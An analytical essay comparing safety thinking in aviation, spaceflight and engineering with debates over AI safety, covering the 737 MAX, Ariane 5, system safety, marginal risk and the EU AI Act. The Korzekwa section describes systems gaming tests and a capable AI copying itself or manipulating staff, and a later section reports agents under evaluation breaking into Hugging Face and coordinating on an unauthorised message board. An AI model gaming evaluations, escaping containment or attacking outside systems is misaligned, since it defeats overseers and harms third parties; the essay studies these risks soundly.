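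Annual figures for aviation accidents are noisy. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, one more than in 2024, and 394 people on board died. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, and IATA's definition is broader. A single crash, of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, accounted for 260 of the deaths. Only partial figures exist for 2026, and a trade-press headline from the end of June, *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (Angel, 2026), describes the reverse of ICAO's result for 2025. Longer averages are more informative. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million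 in 2012–2016.

None of these totals separates the aircraft from everything else that improved. Barnett credits training and regulators as well as technology. The best evidence about design comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts Western-built jets into four generations by the equipment in them:

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
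|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials, gauges and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Specific engineering changes reduced certain kinds of accident. Pilots used to fly sound aircraft into mountains because they did not know where they were. Third-generation jets, which had map displays and terrain warnings, had 87 percent fewer fatal accidents of this type than second-generation jets. In fourth-generation jets, a computer processes the pilot's commands and can block one that would make the aircraft stall. Fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 91 percent.

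Airbus sells fourth-generation jets and made 79 percent of the fourth-generation flights in 2025, so it has an interest in this comparison. The rates for the two oldest generations date from about 1981 and 2008, when much besides the aircraft was different. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is fairer because both figures are averages over the ten years to 2025, though the newer jets may have gone mostly to richer and more careful airlines. Airbus leaves out the Air India crash until investigators have classified it, but fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so one more accident would raise a ten-year rate only slightly. If the risk came only from the kind of machine, a threefold difference among jets would be hard to explain.

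### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, but Airbus lists it with the third generation. It updated an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and its engines were larger and heavier than those on earlier 737s. According to Business Jet Traveler, the new engines changed how the aircraft behaved near a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Boeing's engineers compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

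An external sensor measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly gave a steep angle during a normal climb, MCAS pushed the nose down anyway. The pilots could pull the nose back up, but the sensor was still wrong, so MCAS pushed it down again.

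In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) gives the suspected cause as repeated dives triggered by faulty sensor readings. In November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive warning that a bad sensor could force the aircraft into a dive, but the MAX stayed in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. According to AOPA's *Pilots offer insights on Boeing 737 crashes*, satellite tracks showed the pilots trying to stop a descent like the one in Indonesia.

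More than 40 countries had banned the Boeing 737 Max by the time the FAA grounded it on 13 March, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) covers only the 737-8 and 737-9, so older 737s and other jets kept flying. A week later, the FAA (2019) told foreign regulators that investigators had found "some similarities between the two accidents".

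Although the MAX had crashed only twice, regulators could compare its record with that of other jets. Suppose it had made half a million flights by then. At the average rate for third-generation jets, 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, the expected number would be 0.07, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 400. Regulators also had a suspected mechanism, in software that the older 737s did not have. Both kinds of evidence suggested a problem with the MAX's design, which was no reason to ground an Airbus.

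Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing agrees with NTSB and FAA to temporarily ground 737 MAX models* (2019) describes new Boeing software that limits how far MCAS can move the tail when a reading is wrong, so that the pilots can still raise the nose with their own controls. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required each aircraft to have the corrections before it flew again, and airlines to complete new pilot training and maintenance. None of the seven jets on Airbus' list of losses for 2025 was a MAX. The case supports the view that danger lies in the engineering about as well as one case can, although the training requirement suggests that the FAA did not think the software was the only fault.

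### Learning from crashes

TIME's editor added a note beside LeCun's remarks about turbojets, saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. "Thousands" is an understatement, since *Flying safer than ever*, by Cirium, puts passenger deaths at an average of 680 a year in the 2000s and typically about 1,000 a year before that, or 20,000 over two decades at the earlier rate. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing everyone on board. Engineers then put a Comet cabin in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. What they learned from the crashes helped make later jets safer.

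Most people would say the result was worth having, but it depended on the size of each accident. Suppose a new kind of machine has fifty hidden faults, and engineers discover each one only when it causes an accident. If each accident kills 100 people, 5,000 people die before all the faults are found, spread over many years and many countries. If each accident kills a million, finding all the faults would take fifty million deaths, and people would abandon the machine long before it was safe. If one accident could kill everybody, nobody would be left to correct even the first fault. So the turbojet argument applies only where society can survive the failures.

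LeCun can reply that the early failures of AI will be small. He told Digital Watch's audience that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event, and that engineers will first build systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which gives them time to learn. The plan is reasonable, provided the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Fatigue cracks, for example, grow in small and large aircraft for the same reasons. But a tendency to deceive the people in charge might not show up in a system that is too weak to do so.

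Surviving a failure is also not enough, because somebody has to find out what went wrong and act on it in time. Boeing had been working on new software for months when the second MAX crashed. Aviation does this better than most industries, but unevenly. IATA found that states had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The figure was 81 percent in the group of former Soviet states and 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. *IATA warns only half of air accident probes yield public final reports* (Orban, 2026), published in November, reported that about half of investigations end in a public final report.

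Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed LeCun in 2025, objected that jetliners are among the most heavily regulated machines in the world, while AI has hardly any regulation. LeCun answered that AI systems for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also have to pass tests before a government will allow them, and that chatbots escape such rules because their risk of major harm is small. His answer works for a system with one stated use, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose system because a regulator cannot test every use people will find for it.

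### Downer on why jets are unusual

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that other industries cannot simply copy what aviation did. He thinks tests and calculations cannot establish reliability as high as a jet's, although people tend to assume that this is how engineers know a jet is reliable. One reason is the amount of testing it would take. Another is that a test never quite matches real service, so somebody has to judge which differences matter.

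Some accidents therefore happen even though everyone acted sensibly on what they knew, and Downer calls these rational accidents. One of his examples is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Small fatigue cracks had joined into one long tear, which engineers had expected the structure to prevent. American investigators put more of the blame on the airline's maintenance. A rational accident needs only one mistaken belief about one part, whereas Perrow's normal accidents require several faults to coincide in a complex system. Engineers also learn more from rational accidents, because a mistaken theory of how metal cracks affects every aircraft built on it and they can correct it, while a coincidence of small faults may never recur.

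Jet engineers have had exceptional opportunities to learn in this way. Airlines fly jets tens of millions of times a year, so rare faults show up, and investigators can usually examine the wreckage. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so most of what engineers learn from one model applies to the next. Downer argues that other catastrophic technologies, such as nuclear reactors, lack this history because there are far fewer of them and their designs differ more. If a fleet has its first serious accident only after 25 years, many of the machines will be near retirement before engineers can learn from the accident.

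The 737 MAX fits Downer's account well. Boeing kept an old, familiar airframe but changed the engines and added software, and the good record of earlier 737s was a poor guide to what was new.

An engineer might answer that people can find faults without waiting for disasters, because minor failures are much more frequent and can reveal the same faults. Of the 51 accidents IATA counted in 2025, 43 killed nobody, and the most common types included scraped tails and landing-gear trouble. This approach works when small and large failures share their causes, but Sagan's nuclear near misses suggest that organisations may not learn from small failures. Millions of people can use copies of one AI model, so experience builds up faster than it did with jets. But developers often replace a model within months, and the changes are usually larger than those from one airliner to the next. A long record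 with the old model may therefore be a poor guide to the new one, which is the problem Downer describes.

### Korzekwa on testing the finished product

LeCun's comparison assumes that engineers can test a machine before they trust it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, doubts that this will work for advanced AI. He describes a product safety model in which a company builds a product, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This model suits a car's brake line, which cannot hurt the public until the car is on the road, but Korzekwa gives two reasons why it does not suit advanced AI.

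Good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. In an experiment with simulated organisms, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop them evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, so they passed the test and kept reproducing outside it. In another case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts on camera. Instead of gripping the object, the hand learned to block the camera's view of it, which looked like a successful grasp on screen.

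Both systems were simple and had nothing like a plan to deceive, but they show that a process that rewards passing a test can produce something that passes for the wrong reason. A jet engine on a test stand does not behave better because engineers are watching, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved better during emissions tests only because people had programmed them to.

The other reason is that a sufficiently capable AI could do harm while its developers are still building and testing it, for example by copying itself to other computers or manipulating the staff. A check before release would then come too late. An experimental jet can also kill its test pilot and people on the ground during testing, but it cannot persuade the staff to release it.

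Korzekwa thinks product-safety rules may be useful alongside other policies, and he does not know which alternatives would work. He calls the problem of verifying that a highly capable AI is safe "unsolved" and says it may stay that way for the foreseeable future, but he does not call it impossible. Someone who places danger in the engineering can therefore accept both his points and conclude that the necessary engineering does not exist yet. They would have to move the safety checks back into development and contain a system before they knew how capable it was. They could also follow LeCun and look for a design that is safe by construction, so that less depends on the final test. But then they could no longer rely on the history of the turbojet, which airlines put into service with hidden faults that engineers corrected after people had died.

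## The view that danger lies in the whole system in use

Even a perfect test of an AI model would leave out the people who use it, the software connected to it and the work they give it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT and one of Perrow's critics, argues that nobody can establish safety by examining a part alone, because safety is a property of the whole system. She told MIT News that her field, system safety, began with the aerospace engineers who built America's intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. The military had first tried standard safety methods on its complex new weapons, but the methods missed problems in how the parts affected one another, and many losses and near misses followed.

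### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines a valve's reliability as the probability that it will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. Engineers can measure that on a test bench. But she considers it meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing which plant it is in. A jammed valve that is a nuisance on a garden hose might cause a disaster on a reactor's cooling line. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system.

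A thing can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable, as examples based on hers show:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger, in an empty desert | The same gun in a crowded shopping mall |
| **Unreliable** | An operator who ignores a procedure that would have caused an accident | An operator who ignores a procedure that would have prevented one |

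The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training when they cut back the emergency water, so they acted reliably but unsafely. Greater reliability can also make an accident worse. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it does more damage.

Leveson's fullest example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. It sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did. The captain could not see the doors and had no warning light. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach one of the car decks at high tide, so the crew had filled tanks at the front of the ship to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers, so the water that came in ran to one side when the ferry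 turned. A sister ship had once made a crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

Leveson says that the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable each made sensible decisions given the information they had. It is hard to say the same of the crewman who was asleep, but one person's lapse should not be enough to sink a ship. Her remedy is to write down what the whole system must never do, such as let a ship leave port with its doors open, and then assign a person or install a device to prevent it.

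Leveson also uses "hazard" differently from Kletz. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. A ferry at sea with open doors is a hazard in this sense, but chlorine in a sound tank is not. So when Kletz says the hazard is in the material and Leveson says it is in the system, they disagree partly about what the word means.

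A judgement about a whole system also goes out of date. Leveson argues that organisations under pressure to save time and money drift towards greater risk through small, reasonable adjustments. She thinks it was no coincidence that several of Bhopal's safeguards were out of action on the same night. An inspector might have been right to approve the plant some years earlier.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, flew for about 40 seconds on 4 June 1996 before it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's movements. Engineers had reused the unit from Ariane 4 with almost the same software.

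Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They did this once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked well.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to that speed became too large for the software to convert from one number format to another. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed those values either could not get too large or had a wide margin.

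The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense if a component has failed at random, because a backup can take over. But the backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

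The board noted that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit for that flight path. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

Someone who places danger in the engineering could also claim this case, since the board blames errors in specification and design and recommends improving both. But an engineer could have studied the software closely and found nothing wrong with it for Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. The fault appeared only when someone compared the software with the new flight path. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing made a similar inference about the 737 MAX, arguing to regulators that the new subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was evidence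 enough, although the version on the MAX differed in important ways.

If "the system" includes everything that contributed to an accident, Leveson's claim that safety depends on the system is true by definition. The claim is informative only if checks on the parts tend to miss the faults that cause accidents, and she has some evidence that they do for software. She says that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. Lutz studied 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft and found that the dangerous ones came mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft.

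Leveson blames many of these flaws on what she calls the "curse of flexibility". Unlike a steel bridge, a program has no physical limit on its complexity, so programmers can easily write one that nobody fully understands.

### Phishing emails and the missing context

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A "model" here is the trained program at the centre of an AI product, as distinct from the filters, interface and users around it.

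Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. Only the file is malicious, and the model writing the email never receives it. A manager with a real deadline could request the same email. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 identical requests come from criminals. A model that refuses them all blocks 10 fraudulent emails and 9,990 honest ones, and further training cannot help it tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which can check where a link leads.

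A model that never wrote anything false would not prevent disinformation. A propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. Proponents of this view cite research in which true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all such images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, because users lose much less when a model refuses every nude image than when it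 refuses every email.

They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They accept that studying the model makes sense when people may rely on its mistaken legal or medical advice. They also want developers to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

The argument is weaker when they turn to biological weapons. To be sure that a model could not help a bioterrorist, they say, it would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. But no engineer can meet that standard of absolute safety. A model that refused only the most dangerous requests would still make an attack harder, while inconveniencing relatively few biologists. They also judged that the information was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and somebody has to repeat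 it as models improve. They recommend testing models for early warning that it no longer holds.

Developers can also supply some of the missing context by verifying who users are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes doing this, for example by checking that users work at a recognised institution. A verified biologist could then get an answthat the model would refuse to give an anonymous user. Existing safeguards usually infer context from the request itself, so an adversary can mislead them by inventing a harmless reason for asking.

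AI agents have more context than the chatbots of 2024. If a single agent finds the victim, writes the email and builds the web page behind the link, its context includes most of the scheme. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several agents, so the phishing argument is weaker for agents but still applies.

### Why Dobbe distrusts general-purpose AI

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, had already applied Leveson's ideas to AI in 2022. One of his cases was a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver. The car was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it hit a truck crossing the road. American investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise a crossing truck and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Either an attentive driver or a system that recognised the truck might have prevented the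 crash.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. He argues that the report confuses the safety of AI with the reliability of models. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

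On this reasoning, no model can be inherently safe or unsafe, whatever its test results, because either verdict would judge one part of the system without its context. Yet Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" when he asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, and he concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

Dobbe reaches this conclusion because an argument for safety has to start from a stated use, and a general-purpose system has no single use. Large models are also an extreme case of Leveson's curse of flexibility, because even their developers understand little of how they work internally. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the people who trained the model may know nothing about the hospital or power grid where the product is used. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would prefer a simpler model or no AI at all.

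Strictly, his argument shows that nobody can demonstrate that a general-purpose system is safe, not that it is dangerous. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* uses the more accurate word "unassurable" and would therefore keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Pennycook applied the same rule at Runcorn, where the developer had to show that the homes would be safe. The rule is sensible for nuclear weapons but would be excessive for a program that suggests recipes.

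The weather forecasts also count against Dobbe's broader conclusion, because they show that people can build a safe system around an unreliable model. Generality by itself can't be the problem either, since Leveson describes the computer as a general-purpose machine that becomes an autopilot when someone loads the right software, and nobody first has to prove that computers are safe for every purpose. But engineers can specify and check an autopilot's behaviour much more closely than anyone can check a large language model's. If that is the difference, Dobbe's distrust should depend on how predictable the models are, and that could change.

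### Benchmarks and safety frameworks

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to how developers now try to show that their models are safe. Kroll and colleagues examine benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. A good score for fairness, alignment or resistance to attack describes a component of a system. They consider such scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety.

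One example is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that this measure would cause it. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

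Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that frontier safety frameworks make models secure rather than making systems safe. In these frameworks, leading AI companies name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards if a model acquires them. Security here means enforcing a policy that the owner wrote, while safety means keeping the risk from the whole system within what society will tolerate. A gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but the law and the training and customs of gun owners do most to keep people from being shot.

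Singhal is right that a company cannot decide for society how much risk is tolerable. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still impose a risk that the public would reject. But Singhal also gives a good reason to work on the model itself. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so a single flaw can reach every product built on it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the kind that disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance units. A hospital can guard against the flaw in its own system, but thousands of other customers would each have to do the same.

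### Where safeguards work best

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024). He argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes skill. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

This claim is about where to act, so it is compatible with Leveson's view of what safety is. A stronger valve may be the best way to make a plant safer, even though the valve's strength is not the same as the plant's safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Changing the model makes least sense for the phishing email, and most sense when an output is harmful in almost any context or when many customers would otherwise have to correct the same flaw.

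*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) similarly divides AI safety into two parts. Upstream safety concerns what a model can do before anyone chooses an application for it, such as help someone make a weapon or evade human control. Downstream safety concerns a particular system in use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail resident. In a factory, the people most at risk may be the maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

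Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be installed. The car industry's main safety standard allows for a "safety element out of context", which suggests that Leveson's "meaningless" is too strong. But one of the three advised on an electric motor that a car maker could install in several ways, such as one at each wheel or one on the rear axle, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so analysing it out of context would be harder still.

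McDermid and colleagues hope each side can borrow from the other. For example, developers often protect a model with several guardrails, and a safety engineer would ask whether one trick could get past all of them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the same research centre at the University of York, accordingly proposes one method for both narrow and general-purpose AI. Developers would build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

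### When an agent leaves its context

All of this assumes that designers know in advance where a system will operate. A valve stays in its pipe, and even Ariane's software ran only where engineers had installed it. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

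If OpenAI's safety analysis had treated the evaluation as the whole context of use, it would have left out the company that the agents attacked. Leveson could answer that the analysis should have used a wider system boundary. The computers meant to contain the agents and the staff meant to watch them were as much a part of the system as the model was.

That answer is correct, but it makes the model more important. To decide how wide to draw the system's boundary, engineers have to know what the agents can reach and what they might try to do. They can treat a weak chatbot as confined to its chat window, but for a strong agent the system may include any computer it can break into. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such because they think these questions distract from how components interact in real systems. But the July incident suggests that people cannot analyse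 those interactions without asking what the AI component can do.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems by their use, but some general-purpose models by their capabilities. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while similar software that recommends films does not. As Singhal described the law in November 2026, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it. These duties apply to the people who use and oversee the model, as Leveson would want.

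The Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their customers do. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The duties address "systemic risk", which the Act links to a model's "high-impact capabilities". As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor object that policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing thresholds of this kind.

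The two approaches can treat the same model very differently. A small program that screens job applicants is high-risk even if it can do nothing else. The systemic-risk rules apply to a very capable model even if a particular customer uses it only to correct spelling. If a company builds a hiring tool on a very capable model, both sets of rules apply, and the model's provider and the employer have separate duties.

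Dobbe thinks the Act relies too heavily on product safety standards, which focus on technical measures and so cannot be enough by themselves. But even the Act's rules for the most capable models partly account for context, since providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from use as well as development. A provider often doesn't know what its customers will build, so it has to consider a wide range of possible uses, as the engineers did with the electric motor.

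## The view that a risk can only be judged against an alternative

Even a provider that foresaw every use of its model would have to decide how much risk is too much. Some people say that nobody can decide this by looking at one system alone, because people choose between options. A town that closes its nuclear plant still needs electricity, and a passenger who refuses a driverless car still has to get home. On this view, a risk figure means little until it is compared with the risk of the alternative, such as the deaths per unit of electricity from coal or the crashes that human drivers cause.

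On this view, calling a technology "inherently unsafe" is an incomplete judgment unless the speaker says what should replace it. Perrow partly agreed, since he weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it.

### Starr's deaths per hour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to work out how much risk the public will accept for a given benefit. Starr assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident records should reveal those balances, and engineers could use them to set targets for new technologies. *Managing Technological Hazards* credits this paper with starting the professional comparison of hazards.

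Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, the deaths from an activity divided by the total hours people spend exposed to it. A table in Physics Today (1970) lists riding in a private car in the United States at 0.95 deaths per million hours. If 100 million people each spent an hour a day in cars, about 35,000 of them would die each year at that rate. Deaths per hour can be used to compare skiing with electricity, but the choice of unit affects the result. A jet travels perhaps twelve times as far in an hour as a car, so if the two were equally deadly per hour, the jet would be twelve times safer per mile.

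Starr measured benefits in money: miners' wages, what people spent on voluntary activities, and what involuntary activities contributed to people's income. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. If one person in 100 dies of disease each year, that is about 1.1 deaths per million hours, and the risk of car travel was slightly lower.

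### Why past behaviour is a poor guide

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with his own data, and most of the neat results disappeared. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, but miners would expect some pay even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for the work itself, the remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk rather than with its cube. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones, despite having fewer accidents.

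In the best fit for voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit. The curve for involuntary activities rested on four points, one of which was natural disasters. Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, because natural disasters have no benefit. Without it, the risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would then justify 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, which leaves little basis for a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

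The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an estimate based on the industry's output would be at most $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the justified risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

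The main problem is that people can put up with a risk without accepting it, and better data would not have solved this. Car travel grew about sevenfold as it became safer, but incomes grew about fourfold over the same period, so perhaps more people could afford cars. People also choose with poor information. Someone who insulated a house with asbestos before hearing of its dangers had not agreed to the risk of lung disease. Others have few alternatives, and a miner in a town with one employer may have had no better offer. Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk matters to people. They doubted only that anyone could derive a simple law of acceptance from accident statistics, and they noted that others often dropped Starr's caveats.

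### Accepting options

In *Acceptable risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) kept the comparison but did not look for a law. They argued that people accept options, which come with risks, benefits and costs, rather than risks in themselves, and that the best option depends on what else is available. No single number can therefore define the acceptable level of risk for every purpose.

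Suppose an operation kills two patients in 100. If the disease would otherwise kill 30 in 100, most patients would choose the operation. If someone then develops a drug that works equally well and kills one in 1,000, hardly anyone should choose the operation, although it is as dangerous as before. The earlier patients accepted a 2 percent risk of death because the alternative was worse, so a regulator would be wrong to infer from their choice that a 2 percent risk is acceptable whatever the alternative.

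This view can be reconciled with HSE's refusal to tolerate some risks whatever the benefit. Doing without an activity is usually an option, and a fixed limit can express the judgement that doing without is better. A harder problem is that the best option available may still be terrible. Before the drug, the operation was the right choice, but few people would have called it safe. Comparing options can therefore show which one to choose without showing whether its risk is below anyone's tolerance level.

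### Marginal risk and open AI models

The same reasoning entered the AI debate through the concept of marginal risk, the added risk that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted developers to assess. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the concept to open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall an open model or see what people do with it, but a model that gives facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

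They proposed six steps for assessing a particular misuse, and worked through two cases:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
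| List existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models | Vast numbers of images; users can adapt a model to depict one person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against distribution |
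| State the assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and the balance does not shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Older tools existed in both cases, so their existence alone could not determine the added risk. The judgments differed because open models made the images much easier to produce without giving defenders a matching advantage.

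A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found that six had left the analysis incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make the studies wrong.

The 2024 verdict on software flaws depended on the last step, whose assumption is now much less plausible. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This does not prove that open models now add a large risk, because Astra is not an open model and defenders can use strong models too. But somebody would have to repeat all six steps before relying on the 2024 verdict.

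Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and covers only known dangers. Hansson wanted lifeboats as protection against unknown dangers.

### Choosing the baseline

The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines for a new AI model, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

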